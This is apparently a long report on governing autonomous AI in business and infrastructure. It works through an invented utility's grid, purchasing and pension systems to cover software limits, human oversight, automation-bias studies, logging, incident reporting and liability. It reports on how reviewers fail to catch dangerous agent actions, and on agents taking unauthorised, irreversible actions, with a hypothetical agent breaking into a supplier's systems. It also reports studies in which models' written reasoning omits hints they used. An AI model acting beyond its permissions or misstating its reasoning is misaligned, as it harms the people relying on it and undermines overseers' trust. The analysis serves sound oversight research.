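In 2021 someone changed a setting at a water plant in Oldsmar, Florida, so that the plant would add more than 100 times the usual amount of sodium hydroxide, a caustic chemical. An operator noticed and reversed the change. Officials blamed a hacker, but a former city manager later said that an employee had probably done it by accident. The chemical would have been just as dangerous either way, but cybersecurity rules would matter much more if a hacker was responsible.

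A fixed limit can catch a value that extreme fairly easily, but a plausible one is harder to catch. Suppose an AI system at another plant chooses the chlorine set point, with the goal of using as little chlorine as possible. The developer trained it on data from two mild winters, from which it learned that 0.6 milligrams per litre is enough, and it keeps that set point during an unusually cold January.

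Chlorine's effect depends roughly on its concentration multiplied by its minutes of contact with the water. At this plant the contact time is 30 minutes, so a concentration of 0.6 gives a score of 18. If the plant needs a score of 15 in mild weather but 30 in very cold water, where chlorine works more slowly, the set point for very cold water should be at least 1.0. These numbers are illustrative, but engineers use this kind of calculation.

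| Layer | What it checks | What happens |
|---|---|---|
| Controller | Chlorine matches the set point | It holds the level at exactly 0.6 |
| Gateway | Set point is between 0.5 and 2.0 | It accepts 0.6 |
| Safety trip | Chlorine is between 0.3 and 4.0 | It does nothing |
| Operator | Alarms and readings on the screen | Everything looks normal |
| Drift monitor | Conditions resemble the training data | It warns that the water is unusually cold |
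| Laboratory | Samples contain no harmful bacteria | It may find a problem a day later, after people have drunk the water |

Only the drift monitor gives an early warning, and only the agencies' voluntary advice calls for one. NERC's standards do not cover water. NIS2 would require security measures, but nobody has broken in. The resilience directive would help the company arrange another supply once it knew about the problem. In Montana, a good risk management policy might include a check on cold water, but the company could start using the AI before writing the policy.

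Drinking-water law is the binding rule most likely to catch the mistake. US rules require plants that use rivers and lakes to achieve a minimum level of disinfection, which depends on temperature as well as chlorine and contact time. EU law requires suppliers to verify that disinfection works. These rules concern the water, so they apply whether a person or an AI system chose the set point. But if staff calculate the disinfection level once a day, the plant could supply poorly disinfected water for most of a day before anyone notices.

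The plant should therefore put the legal requirement into the gateway. Ordinary software would divide the required score of 30 by the 30 minutes of contact time, get a minimum of 1.0, and reject the AI's 0.6. It would repeat the calculation whenever the temperature or flow changed, using sensors that the AI cannot alter. Ardwell could do the same with the legal limits on its customers' voltage. Where the law sets no limit, such as on how hard to run an ageing transformer, its engineers would have to set one and be able to justify it.

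## Making human supervision effective

Software limits, like the plant's minimum chlorine level, stop only the mistakes that an engineer has anticipated. Regulators expect people to catch the rest, and they call this human oversight. The term covers three arrangements, which *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) describes by where the person stands in relation to the "loop" of decisions:

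- **In the loop:** a person approves each action before it happens, like an Ardwell buyer who signs off every order.
- **On the loop:** a person watches the system and intervenes when something looks wrong, like an engineer in a control room.
- **Over the loop:** a person sets the objectives and reviews the overall results afterwards, like a committee reading a monthly report.

In practice, a business will let an autonomous AI system take most actions alone and require approval for a few.

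### What Article 14 requires

Article 14 of the EU's AI Act covers only high-risk systems. From December 2027 it would probably apply to Ardwell's grid system, but not to its pension or contract systems. The current text on the European Commission's *Article 14* page requires the provider to design the system so that people can oversee it effectively while it is in use. The oversight must suit the system's risks, autonomy and setting. The provider can build oversight measures into the system or specify them for the deployer to carry out.

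The people assigned to oversee the system must be able to:

- understand what it can and cannot do, and watch for faults and unexpected behaviour
- remain aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on a system's output
- interpret the output correctly
- decide not to use the system, or override or reverse what it has done
- stop it in a way that leaves it in a safe state.

For a power network, a safe state usually means handing control to the conventional program rather than switching everything off. According to *EU AI Act human oversight*, an unofficial guide, Article 26(2) also makes the deployer responsible for the overseers' competence, training, authority and support.

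Article 14 does not require a person to approve each action, although it does require two people to confirm a match from remote biometric identification, with some exceptions. It also does not set a minimum share of errors that overseers must catch. Ardwell could therefore have the training certificates and the stop button while its staff miss most of the system's mistakes. A regulator could argue that such oversight is not "effective", but would need evidence of how well the staff catch mistakes.

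### Whether people notice the errors

*Automation*, Skitka's report for NASA, describes a classic experiment on automation bias. Eighty students operated a simple flight simulator, half of them with a computer aid that announced events and told them how to respond. Of 100 events, the aid failed to announce six and gave wrong instructions for another six. The students knew that the aid could be wrong and that their instruments were always right.

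The aid improved students' overall performance but made them much worse at handling its failures. Students with the aid responded correctly to about 89 of the 100 events, compared with 84 for students without it. But they missed an average of 2.44 of the six events it failed to announce, while students without it missed 0.18. Students with the aid also followed an average of 3.92 of its six wrong instructions.

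Professional pilots made similar mistakes. Aviation Today's *Safety in Avionics Blindly Following the Computer* (2000) describes a simulator trial in which nearly all the pilots shut down an engine after a false fire warning. The same pilots said afterwards that the warning alone would not be enough to diagnose a fire.

The largest recent experiment involves an AI agent that writes software. *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that Anthropic hired 1,053 testers and replaced one of the agent's requests for permission with a clearly dangerous command. Only 13.6% of the testers refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more requests. The testers were not working on their own projects, so they had less reason to be careful. Anthropic was also making the case for its own automated check, which blocked 89% of the same commands.

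Human supervisors did better in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026). The 113 participants supervised a simulated assistant through 18 actions, seven of which went beyond what the user had asked for, such as buying a lounge pass. Those who had to approve or reject each action individually blocked about 60% of the seven. But the session was short and more than a third of the actions were unwanted, so participants had good reason to stay alert.

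Yan also asked some participants to set rules in advance, and they blocked only about 40% of unwanted actions. They could choose "allow", "ask" or "never" for each type of action, and chose "ask" for 114 of 140 rules. When the assistant then asked about unwanted actions, they approved two thirds of them. Advance rules like Ardwell's list of forbidden contract terms work only if someone is willing to prohibit actions outright.

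Errors are harder to catch when the work looks finished. In *Looks Fine to Me*, Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026) gave 36 programmers code from an AI agent that passed the visible tests but sometimes contained a hidden defect. The programmers fixed 28 of 71 defects. They spent an average of 10.8 minutes on tasks where they caught the defect and 5.8 minutes on tasks where they missed it. When they failed to fix a defect, they still usually rated their confidence at four or five out of five, so a supervisor's confidence is poor evidence that the work is right.

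Expertise only partly protects human supervisors from being misled by an AI system's errors. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, describes a test in which 27 radiologists saw suggestions that they believed came from an AI system. When the suggestion was wrong, the accuracy of the least experienced fell from about 80% to 20%, and that of the most experienced from about 82% to 46%.

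Supporting evidence can make a wrong answer more persuasive. Chanda, Wies and colleagues (2026), in *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance*, tested 46 physicians, whose accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6% with an AI assistant. When a physician was right at first and the assistant was wrong, the physician kept the right answer in 23 of 25 cases if the assistant's citations did not seem to support its answer, but in only 8 of 23 if they did. These are small numbers, but Ardwell should expect a buyer to be less critical of a bad price when a market report is attached.

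*Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (2026) points out that most research on oversight uses artificial checking tasks. The exact percentages are therefore a poor guide to Ardwell's control room. But pilots, programmers and doctors all missed errors they had the information to catch, and Ardwell has no good reason to assume that its own staff would do better.

### Why supervision gets weaker

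When a system is more accurate, its supervisor has fewer errors to find, and people are bad at finding rare things. *The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect* (Caruso, Fox and colleagues, 2026) reports that people searching images miss about 10% of targets when targets are common and 30% to 40% when they are rare. Airport screeners and radiologists show the same pattern. *Low prevalence targets are primarily missed due to mind wandering* (Dewis, Hout and colleagues, 2026) attributes most misses of rare targets to wandering attention.

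Greater accuracy is still desirable. Suppose a system's error rate falls from 10% to 1%, while its reviewer's miss rate rises from 10% to 35%. The errors that get past review then fall from 10 to 3.5 per 1,000 actions. That is an improvement, but much smaller than the tenfold one a buyer might expect from the system's error rates alone.

Workload makes people approve requests without reading them. Anthropic found that users of its coding agent approve 97% of permission requests, though most of the requests are probably harmless. Software practitioners interviewed for *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026) described clicking through familiar requests and skipping reviews under time pressure. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examines 290 reports of incidents with AI agents and finds that missing or ineffective user review contributed to 105. In 80 of those, the agent acted on automatic approval,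 which some users turn on to avoid hundreds of requests per session. Other users read the request but could not tell what the command would do.

The speed of AI systems adds to the workload of the people supervising them. After talking to firms, the DRCF (2026) suggested that releasing new abilities in stages and monitoring them in real time could help human checks keep up.

The loss of manual skills that worries infrastructure agencies also affects supervision. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026) connects it to the "irony of automation", a 1983 argument that the more a machine does, the less prepared its operator is when it fails. An Ardwell buyer who has not negotiated for two years may no longer know what a transformer should cost.

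### What helps, and what does not

Some obvious remedies fail. In a second experiment, with 144 students, Skitka found that it made no significant difference to add a second person, tell people they must verify the aid's instructions, or display the word "Verify" beside each instruction. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*, a review about medical education, reports that explanations do not consistently reduce automation bias and sometimes increase trust in wrong answers.

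Teaching the students about automation bias worked better, cutting the number of wrong instructions they followed from 3.84 to 2.59 out of six. This gives some support to Article 14's emphasis on awareness. But the trained students still followed more than 40% of the wrong instructions and were no better at noticing events that the aid failed to announce.

Planting known errors for supervisors to find is promising. Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues (2026), in *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials*, asked students to find a letter that appeared in only 10% of displays. The students found more of the real targets when the researchers added displays that contained the letter and gave feedback on each added display. But the planted targets had to resemble the real ones. *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols* reports that planted cases were no better than having two people screen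 each case.

Ardwell could plant orders with misplaced decimal points and block them before they reach the supplier. This would keep its buyers alert to that kind of mistake, though probably not to unfamiliar ones. Ardwell would also learn how many of the planted errors its buyers catch, which few businesses know.

Giving people fewer, more meaningful decisions probably also helps. Users of Anthropic's agent reject 39% of the plans it proposes but only 3% of its individual permission requests. Plans may need more changes, though, so the difference doesn't prove that people review them better. *Let the Agent Do It?* also suggests that each request should state whether the action can be undone.

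Mitchell and colleagues recommend rotating supervisors and giving them regular practice without AI, such as the monthly shift suggested for Ardwell's control room. These proposals are sensible, but they come from a position paper and have not been tested.

Another AI system can do the routine checking. In Anthropic's experiment, the automated check alone would have stopped 937 of the 1,053 dangerous commands, and adding the testers would have raised that to only 943. Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to production infrastructure themselves.

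### The cost of checking everything

Suppose Ardwell's contract system proposes 1,200 actions a day and a reviewer spends 30 seconds on each. That takes 10 hours a day, which is too much for one person. If 1% of the proposals are bad, there are 12 errors a day, and a reviewer who catches 70% of them lets an average of 3.6 through.

A 70% catch rate is consistent with the research on rare targets, but it may be too high for someone who clicks "approve" all day. At the 13.6% catch rate in Anthropic's experiment, a reviewer would miss more than 10 of the 12 errors in the same 10 hours of work.

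Now suppose that 60 of the 1,200 actions are large or hard to reverse. An error in one of these costs €50,000, while any other error costs €20 to fix. The error rate is 1% in both groups. For the last row, we assume a reviewer who spends five minutes on an action catches 90% of errors.

| What the reviewer checks | Hours a day | Large errors that pass | Small errors that pass | Average daily loss |
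|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0 | 0.60 | 11.4 | €30,228 |
| All 1,200 actions, 30 seconds each | 10 | 0.18 | 3.4 | €9,068 |
| The 60 large actions, 30 seconds each | 0.5 | 0.18 | 11.4 | €9,228 |
| The 60 large actions, 5 minutes each | 5 | 0.06 | 11.4 | €3,228 |

Checking only the large actions takes half an hour and prevents almost as much loss as checking everything. Checking the rest takes another nine and a half hours and saves about €160, or €17 an hour, which is probably less than the reviewer's pay. If the reviewer instead spends some of that time checking the large actions more closely, this saves another €6,000 a day, even though three times as many errors get through in total as when the reviewer checks everything.

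The result depends on sorting the actions correctly. As with high-impact actions on the grid, Ardwell should set the sorting rules instead of leaving them to the AI system. It also needs to check a sample of the small actions, in case the same €20 error starts happening 1,000 times a day.

### Choosing an arrangement

How much harm occurs before a person can stop a system depends on how fast the harm grows and how long the person takes:

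harm before stopping = harm per minute × minutes to notice, understand and stop it

If the business can undo the action, the harm is only the cost of undoing it and any damage in the meantime. If it cannot, and all the harm arrives at once, watching is useless because there is nothing left to stop. This suggests asking four questions in order:

1. Could the business accept all the harm that might build up before the next scheduled review? If so, it can review afterwards.
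2. If not, could a person notice, understand and stop the problem before the harm became unacceptable? If so, a person can watch and intervene.
3. If not, can the action wait while a person studies it? If so, a person should approve it first.
4. If it cannot wait, no human arrangement is adequate. Separate software or equipment must limit the harm, or the business should not give the AI system that task.

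**Investing.** Suppose a fault in the pension system's trading would lose €2,000 a minute, and Ardwell can accept a loss of €50,000. A review at the end of an eight-hour trading day would be too late, because the loss could already be €960,000. Having a trader watch the system would be adequate if the trader needs one minute to notice the problem and nine to understand it, because the loss would be about €20,000. If the trader uses the kill switch first and investigates afterwards, the loss might be only €4,000, plus the cost of selling any unwanted shares.

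**Contracting.** The contract system proposes accepting a €300,000 offer for a transformer. Acceptance may bind Ardwell immediately, so a buyer who only monitors the system could notice a mistake too late. The offer is open until tomorrow and takes a buyer 20 minutes to check, so the buyer should approve it before the system accepts.

**Infrastructure.** The grid system changes its settings every five minutes, and a bad change could overload a line within two minutes. An operator would need ten minutes to work out what was wrong, which is too slow either to step in after a bad change or to approve each change in advance. The gateway's limits and the protective relays therefore have to prevent the damage. Article 14 would still require someone who can stop the system, and Ardwell would still need its manual fallback, but Ardwell should not rely on either to prevent the overload.

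### The supervisor who takes the blame

Critics of human oversight argue that it can protect the business more than the public. If Ardwell's operator has 30 seconds to approve each change and a line catches fire, Ardwell can blame the operator for approving the change. The researcher Madeleine Clare Elish called such a person a "moral crumple zone", after the part of a car that absorbs the force of a crash. Mitchell and colleagues also complain that users bear almost the entire burden of oversight but mostly lack the means to do it well.

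The AI Act could increase that pressure. IAPP's *EU AI Act shines light on human oversight needs* notes that if a system causes harm, it will matter how closely its human overseer followed the provider's instructions. An operator might have followed them as well as anyone could at that speed and still look careless afterwards.

The main reply is that naming a responsible person changes how a firm behaves before anything goes wrong. Someone who expects to answer for a failure has a reason to demand tests, more staff or a later launch. The evidence for this is mixed. Mosier, Skitka and Heers put professional pilots through simulated flights and found that making some of them accountable for their performance had no significant effect. But pilots who felt accountable, whatever the researchers had told them, double-checked the automation more and made fewer errors. Careful pilots may be more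 likely to feel accountable, so the result doesn't show that feeling accountable made them more careful.

The experiment tested operators, though. The reply is more convincing for executives, because they can hire a second operator or refuse to launch the system, while an operator can only try harder. The UK's senior managers regime makes people at that level responsible for taking reasonable steps.

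*Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* describes a condition called "tracing", which requires that someone who understood the system's behaviour could also influence it. To apply this to anyone it plans to name, Ardwell should ask whether that person can delay the launch, see the test results, get more staff and stop the system without permission. If the answers are mostly no, Ardwell has named the wrong person. The operator should answer for ignoring a clear alarm, but the executive should answer if nobody could have done the operator's job properly.

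## Keeping records and reporting incidents

Whether an operator or an executive should answer for a failure depends on what each knew and could have done. Ardwell can prove this only if it kept records at the time. The law requires some of those records, and sometimes a report to an authority.

### The log of a disputed purchase

To reconstruct what an AI system did, an outsider needs to know who authorised the task, what instructions and permissions the system had, and which version of the model was running. They also need to know what data it read, which tools it used, what happened and whether a person intervened.

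Suppose Ardwell needs four relays for a substation but receives 40, and the supplier refuses to take any back. This invented log covers the purchase.

| Time | Entry | Question it answers |
|---|---|---|
| 08:55 | Purchasing manager's written authority no. 31, valid until 31 January | Who authorised the task? |
| 09:00 | Buyer 17 types: "Order four K2 relays for Northgate" | What was the instruction? |
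| 09:00 | May read stock lists and catalogues; may order from 12 suppliers, up to €20,000 without approval | What was the system allowed to do? |
| 09:00 | Negotiator version 3.2, model release of 4 December, settings file 88 | Which system acted? |
| 09:02 | Opens supplier's catalogue (copy saved): "K2 relay, carton of 10, €4,900" | What data did it see? |
| 09:03 | Sends four cartons, €19,600, to the order program, which checks supplier, total and price per relay, and passes the order | Which tools did it use, and what did they check? |
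| 09:04 | Supplier confirms 40 relays | What was the result? |
| 09:40 | Buyer 17 opens the confirmation and does nothing; at 14:10 asks to cancel | Did a person intervene? |

The buyer asked for the right number and the catalogue was clear, but the negotiator ordered four cartons instead of four relays. The order program missed this because nobody had set it up to check quantities. The supplier had little reason to suspect a mistake, so Ardwell will probably have to pay. The last entry could also hurt Ardwell if its contract allows only a short time to reject an unexpected order.

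If the log held only a link to the catalogue instead of the saved copy, and the supplier later edited the page, Ardwell could not prove what the negotiator had read.

Besides keeping the log where the negotiator cannot change it, Ardwell can make tampering visible by adding a short code to each entry, calculated from that entry and the code before it. Anyone who alters the 09:02 entry then has to recalculate its code and every later one to hide the change. An Ardwell employee with full access could do that, so Ardwell should send the latest code to an outside party each day.

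The first entry is the one software is least likely to produce by itself. Blycha, Myint and colleagues (2026) argue in *Law at the Speed of AI* that current technical protocols can show that an AI agent had authorisation to act, but not who is legally responsible for it or whether anyone validly granted that authority. A login record proves that the negotiator could reach the order program, but Ardwell still needs the manager's written authority, or a signed mandate of the kind described earlier, to prove that someone entitled to do so had let the negotiator buy relays.

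Ordinary logs may also omit the last entry. *EU AI Act Article 12 and the Interaction-Trace Gap* argues that they concentrate on inputs, outputs, tool calls and errors, and neglect how people and the system shared the work. It proposes recording when authority passes between them, when a person checks the work and who owns the final decision. This is good practice, but the paper's further claim that the AI Act requires such details for high-risk work shared by people and AI is doubtful. The text on the European Commission's *Article 12* page requires high-risk systems to be able to log events relevant to spotting risks and monitoring their operation, but it requires logs to identify the people who checked a result only for certain biometric systems. This suggests that the legislators chose not to require it elsewhere.

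### Asking the system why it did it

Ardwell could ask the negotiator why it bought 40 relays. It might reply that the substation would need spares for the winter. As with the pension system's explanations, that reason may have had nothing to do with the order, because the model cannot look up the calculations that produced its earlier action.

In *Language Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2023), Miles Turpin and colleagues showed models a series of example questions whose correct answer was always (A). The models then chose (A) more often on new questions, even when it was wrong, and their step-by-step explanations almost never mentioned the pattern. In 2025 Anthropic found a similar weakness in models that write out their reasoning before answering. When Claude 3.7 Sonnet used a hint that researchers had slipped into a question, its written reasoning mentioned the hint only about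 a quarter of the time.

A reason that the negotiator logged before the order is somewhat better evidence than one it gives after the complaint, because the earlier reason could not have been fitted to the outcome. Ardwell could get better evidence still by changing one input, as in the tests suggested for the pension system. It could rerun the purchase 100 times with the saved version of the negotiator, then 100 times with "carton of 10" changed to "single relay". The test needs many runs because the model's responses vary. If the negotiator orders 40 relays in 70 of the first 100 runs and in none of the second 100, the carton listing is very probably the cause.

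### How long to keep the records

Financial firms have kept detailed records of their orders since long before AI. In the US, the SEC's Rule 204-2 requires an investment adviser to record who recommended each transaction and who placed the order. If Ardwell's pension system did both, it is unclear whom the adviser should name. The EU adapted its rules to automated trading earlier, and requires an investment firm to record which trader or algorithm was responsible for an investment decision. But an algorithm's identification code does not show what data the algorithm received or why anyone thought it was ready to trade.

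Under the AI Act, deployers of high-risk systems must keep the automatic logs for as long as suits the system's purpose, and for at least six months (the European Commission's *Article 26*). Mishcon de Reya's *Article 19 Automatically Generated Logs* shows that providers have the same minimum. Both duties cover only logs under the company's control. If the developer hosts the grid system, Ardwell may control very few of the logs, so its contract should require the developer to provide copies.

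Six months is also too short for most disputes. A supplier in England generally has six years to sue for breach of contract, and the limit for sales of goods in most US states is four years. A court may order Ardwell to disclose the log long after the AI Act would have let Ardwell delete it. Ardwell should therefore keep purchase logs for as long as someone could sue over the purchase. It should remove personal details it no longer needs, because European data protection law limits how long it can keep them.

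### What to report, and when

The table compares the main duties to keep records and report incidents. The AI Act's duties for uses such as critical infrastructure start on 2 December 2027.

| Rule | Who must comply | What they keep or report | How long or how soon |
|---|---|---|---|
| US: SEC Rule 204-2 | Investment advisers | Keep records of orders and who made them | Five years |
| US: SEC Rule 17a-4 | Brokers | Keep records of orders and business messages | Three years |
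| EU: investment firm rules | Investment firms | Keep records of orders and transactions | Five years |
| EU: AI Act, Articles 19 and 26 | Providers and deployers of high-risk AI | Keep automatic logs | At least six months |
| EU: AI Act, Article 73 | Providers of high-risk AI, or the deployer if it cannot reach the provider | Report serious incidents | 15 days at most; 10 for a death; two for a widespread infringement or a serious, irreversible disruption of infrastructure |
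| EU: DORA | Financial firms | Report major computer incidents | Four hours after classifying the incident as major, and normally within 24 hours of learning of it; update within 72 hours of the first report; final report within a month of the latest update |
| EU: NIS2 | Essential and important companies | Report significant incidents | Warning in 24 hours; notification in 72 hours; final report within a month of the notification |
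| EU: Critical Entities Resilience Directive | Designated critical entities | Report significant disruption of essential services | 24 hours |
| US: CIRCIA (not yet in force) | Covered infrastructure companies | Report serious cyber incidents and ransom payments | 72 hours for incidents; 24 hours for payments |
| California: SB 53 | Developers of the most powerful AI models | Report critical safety incidents | 15 days; 24 hours if someone is in imminent danger of death or serious injury |
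| New York: RAISE Act (from 1 January 2027) | Large developers of such models | Report critical safety incidents | 72 hours |

DORA, the Digital Operational Resilience Act, requires a company to send its first report within four hours of classifying an incident as major and within 24 hours of noticing it (Advisera's *Commission Delegated Regulation that supports DORA regulation*). If Ardwell's pension business notices a failure at 9 a.m. and classifies it as major at 11 a.m., its first report is due by 3 p.m. It cannot gain much time by delaying the classification, because the 24-hour limit starts at 9 a.m.

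Article 73 of the AI Act requires the provider to report as soon as it has established a link between the system and a serious incident, or a reasonable likelihood of one, so the 15 days are a maximum. The provider can send an incomplete report first. It must also tell the authorities before any investigation that alters the system in a way that could affect later study of the causes (the European Commission's *Article 73*). The European Commission's *Draft Guidance Article 73 AI Act* (2025) lists software updates, changes to settings and overwritten data as alterations to consider. Engineers naturally want to repair a faulty system at once, as Knight Capital's did. Ardwell should switch the grid to its conventional program, then copy the model, settings and logs before letting the developer start repairs.

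If Ardwell, as the deployer, identifies a serious incident, it must immediately tell first the provider and then the authorities. The draft guidance interprets "immediately" as within 24 hours. If the provider does not answer within 24 hours, its reporting duties pass to Ardwell.

CIRCIA, the US Cyber Incident Reporting for Critical Infrastructure Act, became law in 2022, but companies do not have to report incidents under it until CISA's final rule takes effect. CISA missed its October 2025 deadline for the rule and sent it to the White House for review on 1 October 2026. *CISA Expands Incident Reporting Form While CIRCIA Mandate Waits* (Mascellino, 2026) reports that the review was still pending on 10 November and that only federal civilian agencies currently have to report incidents to CISA. *Last Call for Public Comment on DHS Cyber Incident Reporting Rules*, from the law firm Wiley Rein,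 adds that the final text is not public. The final rule may cover different companies and incidents from CISA's 2024 proposal. Ardwell should prepare for the 72-hour reporting deadline without treating it as current law.

The California and New York laws do not apply to Ardwell, even if its negotiator runs on a model they cover, because Ardwell did not develop the model.

### The incidents that trigger nothing

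Most of these reporting duties apply after a cyberattack, an outage or physical harm, but an AI system can do a lot of damage without causing any of them.

Suppose Ardwell's pension system gradually moves 2,000 cautious savers into risky funds, and they lose €3 million. DORA does not apply because it covers events that compromise the security of a firm's computer systems, and nothing did so here. The AI Act's reporting duty does not apply because the pension system is not high-risk. California's law would not apply even if Ardwell had developed the model, because it defines a critical safety incident mainly by death, injury and catastrophic risk, and does not count a fall in the value of shares as damage to property. The UK comes closest to filling this gap, because the FCA's Principle 11 requires a firm to disclose anything about itself that the regulator would reasonably expect to know,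 which should include a loss of this size.

Authorities are even less likely to learn of an unwanted contract. Nobody has to report the 40 relays, and even the €4.8 million switchgear order would trigger none of the reporting duties in the table, though a listed company might have to tell investors about a large enough loss.

The grid system is better covered, though more by infrastructure law than by the AI Act. If the system blacks out a city for six hours, Ardwell would probably have to report the disruption under NIS2 or the resilience directive. For a disruption to be reportable under the AI Act, it must be irreversible as well as serious. The draft guidance's examples, such as the destruction of specialised equipment or the loss of a substation that would take years to replace, are far more lasting than a six-hour blackout.

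The Commission's draft guidance narrows the duty further. Under Article 73, if other EU laws already impose equivalent reporting duties on the provider of a system on the high-risk list, the provider has to report only breaches of fundamental rights. The draft applies this limit to all infrastructure systems, because NIS2 and the resilience directive cover those sectors. Its example of a reportable case is an AI system that cuts power to poorer areas first. But the two directives may apply to Ardwell and not to the software company that sold it the grid system. On the wording of Article 73, that company should still have to report a destroyed substation, and the final guidance ought to say so.

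Reports also go to different authorities, which may never compare them. A fault in one AI model could cause short blackouts on five networks in five countries. Each operator would report an outage to its own national authority, and perhaps only the developer would know that the five were connected. National authorities must immediately notify the Commission of serious incidents under the AI Act, but that duty would not cover blackouts that fall outside Article 73.

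The US has a similar problem. Ampyx Cyber's *CIRCIA Harmonization* notes that a utility may have to report one cyber incident to several federal agencies with different deadlines and definitions. The national cyber director, Sean Cairncross, has said that "a lot of attention" went into fitting the CIRCIA rule into existing requirements, according to Federal News Network's *White House cyber leader says CIRCIA will harmonize incident reporting* (2026). Harmonization may reduce duplication, but it would not extend reporting to AI mistakes that involve no attack. CISA's new voluntary reporting form, released on 9 November, has questions about malware, social engineering, hacking and insider threats, none of which describes an AI model choosing the wrong set point.

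### Whether to require more reports

The argument for wider reporting is that small failures often come before large ones. A regulator that heard about misread cartons from 30 companies could warn the rest before the same fault affected an order for medicines. No single company can see that pattern, and a developer that can see it may prefer not to disclose it.

However, a duty to report every error would be unworkable. In the previous section's example, Ardwell's contract system made 12 errors a day, or 4,380 a year. At half an hour per report, someone would spend six hours a day writing them. A thousand similar companies would send more than 4 million reports a year, and the few that mattered would be very hard to find. The Commission's draft also warns of reports that need no action from the authorities.

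A reporting threshold solves much of this. If Ardwell reported only the large errors that got past a careful reviewer, at 0.06 a day, it would send about 22 reports a year. It could add a quarterly count of smaller errors by type and model version, which it can easily produce from its logs. The count would reveal small errors that many companies share.

Confidentiality is the harder objection. A useful report might reveal a supplier's prices, a customer's savings or a weakness in the grid, and a company may fear that its report will be used against it in court. When companies voluntarily give information to CISA, US law can already protect it from public disclosure. Protection goes further in aviation, where NASA collects confidential reports of near misses from pilots and removes their names, and the aviation regulator generally does not use the reports to punish them. A similar arrangement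 could work for AI errors that cause little harm, but it should not cover serious losses, because the people who lost money need to know whom to claim against.

Without creating a new duty to report, regulators could start by adding the AI system's name, developer and model version to the forms that companies already fill in after an outage or a major computer failure. Authorities dealing with separate blackouts would then have some common details to compare.

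## Who bears the loss when something goes wrong

Incident reports may help regulators prevent future failures, but an injured party needs a legal claim to be compensated. Each kind of claim covers different losses and requires different proof.

Suppose Ardwell's grid system chooses a bad setting and sends a voltage surge down a street in Northern Ireland. A baker who lives above her shop loses £22,100 (the sums in the Ardwell examples are illustrative). Her £12,000 oven catches fire and burns her hand, an injury worth £6,000 in compensation. The surge also destroys the £700 freezer in her flat. She loses £3,000 of sales while she waits for a new oven, and another £400 on the first afternoon because the whole street has no power.

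Northern Ireland is a useful test because its negligence law is much like England's, but it must adopt the EU's new rules on defective products, according to CMS's *Transposition Time Updates*.

### Contract

The baker must show that Ardwell made a promise and broke it, and that the breach caused her loss. If Ardwell promised to keep the voltage within set limits, a meter reading proves the breach, and she doesn't need to show why the AI acted as it did. If it promised only to take reasonable care, she has to prove carelessness. Network companies rarely promise an uninterrupted supply, and their terms often exclude lost profits. She has no contract with the developer.

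Ardwell does have a contract with the developer, but it may not help much. Developers commonly promise that software will work substantially as its documentation describes. If the documentation says only that the system "optimises power flows", one disastrous setting among 100,000 good ones may not breach that promise. Ardwell should ask the developer to promise results, for example that the system will never request a voltage outside a stated range.

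Even then, the contract will probably cap the developer's liability, often at the fees paid over the previous 12 months. English courts can refuse to enforce an unreasonable cap in a supplier's standard terms, but they are reluctant to do so for a large company that could have negotiated a better cap.

### Negligence

The baker can sue for negligence without a contract. She has to prove that the defendant owed her a duty of care, failed to take reasonable care, and so caused a foreseeable kind of harm.

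The UK Jurisdiction Taskforce concluded that someone would usually be liable for harm from an autonomous system, but it made an exception for unforeseeable acts. Blycha and colleagues would keep that exception very narrow. They argue that the law asks whether the kind of harm was foreseeable, not the exact way it happened. Published cases of AI agents taking unauthorised and irreversible actions have also put businesses on notice, so a business cannot use its system's unpredictability as an excuse. This argument is convincing for the surge, because anyone who lets software control voltage can foresee one. It is less convincing when the harm has little to do with the system's job, such as when a purchasing agent breaks into a supplier's computers.

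Courts also weigh the cost of a precaution against the harm it would prevent. If the surge had a 2% chance of happening each year and would cause £5 million of damage, the expected loss would be £100,000 a year, and Ardwell would struggle to justify leaving out a £30,000 voltage limiter.

Autonomy makes it harder to find someone who was careless. The developer may have tested the system sensibly, Ardwell may have installed it as instructed, and the operator may have had no time to react. The baker must also show that more care would have prevented the surge. Rerunning the model might prove this, but the baker would need the model from the developer and the logs from Ardwell.

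The baker cannot recover some of her losses in negligence, however careless Ardwell was. In *Spartan Steel v Martin*, a 1972 English case, contractors cut a factory's power cable. The factory recovered the value of the metal that solidified in its furnace and the profit it would have made on that metal. It could not recover the profit on metal it would have processed while the power was off, because that was pure economic loss, meaning financial loss that does not follow from injury or property damage. On the same reasoning, the baker could recover for her hand, freezer and oven, and for the £3,000 of sales she lost because the oven burned, but not for the £400.

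### The EU's Product Liability Directive

The European Parliament and Council's *Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2024), usually called the Product Liability Directive, would not require the baker to prove that anyone was careless. It applies to products placed on the market or put into service after 8 December 2026. Many guides say 9 December, the date in the original text before it was corrected in May 2026.

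The European Parliament and Council's *Directive on liability for defective products* (2024) treats software as a product, and its preamble confirms that this includes AI systems and software accessed through the cloud. The baker could therefore claim against the developer of the grid system as its manufacturer. If Ardwell had substantially modified the system without the developer's consent before putting it into service, Ardwell would count as a manufacturer too.

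Electricity is also a product. In a 2022 case about a power surge, the EU's Court of Justice held that a French network company was a producer of electricity because it changed the voltage before delivery. The ruling interpreted the previous directive, but its reasoning should still apply. Ardwell may therefore be liable for the surge as the manufacturer of defective electricity, whoever made the software.

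The baker still has to prove a defect, damage and a causal link between them. A product is defective if it lacks the safety people are entitled to expect or that the law requires. Courts must consider the product's ability to keep learning. The preamble says that a manufacturer that designs a product able to develop unexpected behaviour should remain liable for the harm that behaviour causes.

If the baker sued the developer, the directive would help her with proof in several ways:

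1. She presents enough evidence to make her claim plausible, such as voltage readings and a fire report.
2. The court orders the developer to disclose relevant evidence, such as test results and logs, and can require it in a form that she can understand. The order must be proportionate and protect trade secrets.
3. If the developer does not comply, the court presumes that the product was defective. It also does so if the product broke a relevant mandatory safety rule or obviously malfunctioned. The preamble counts the lack of a legally required logging function as breaking such a rule.
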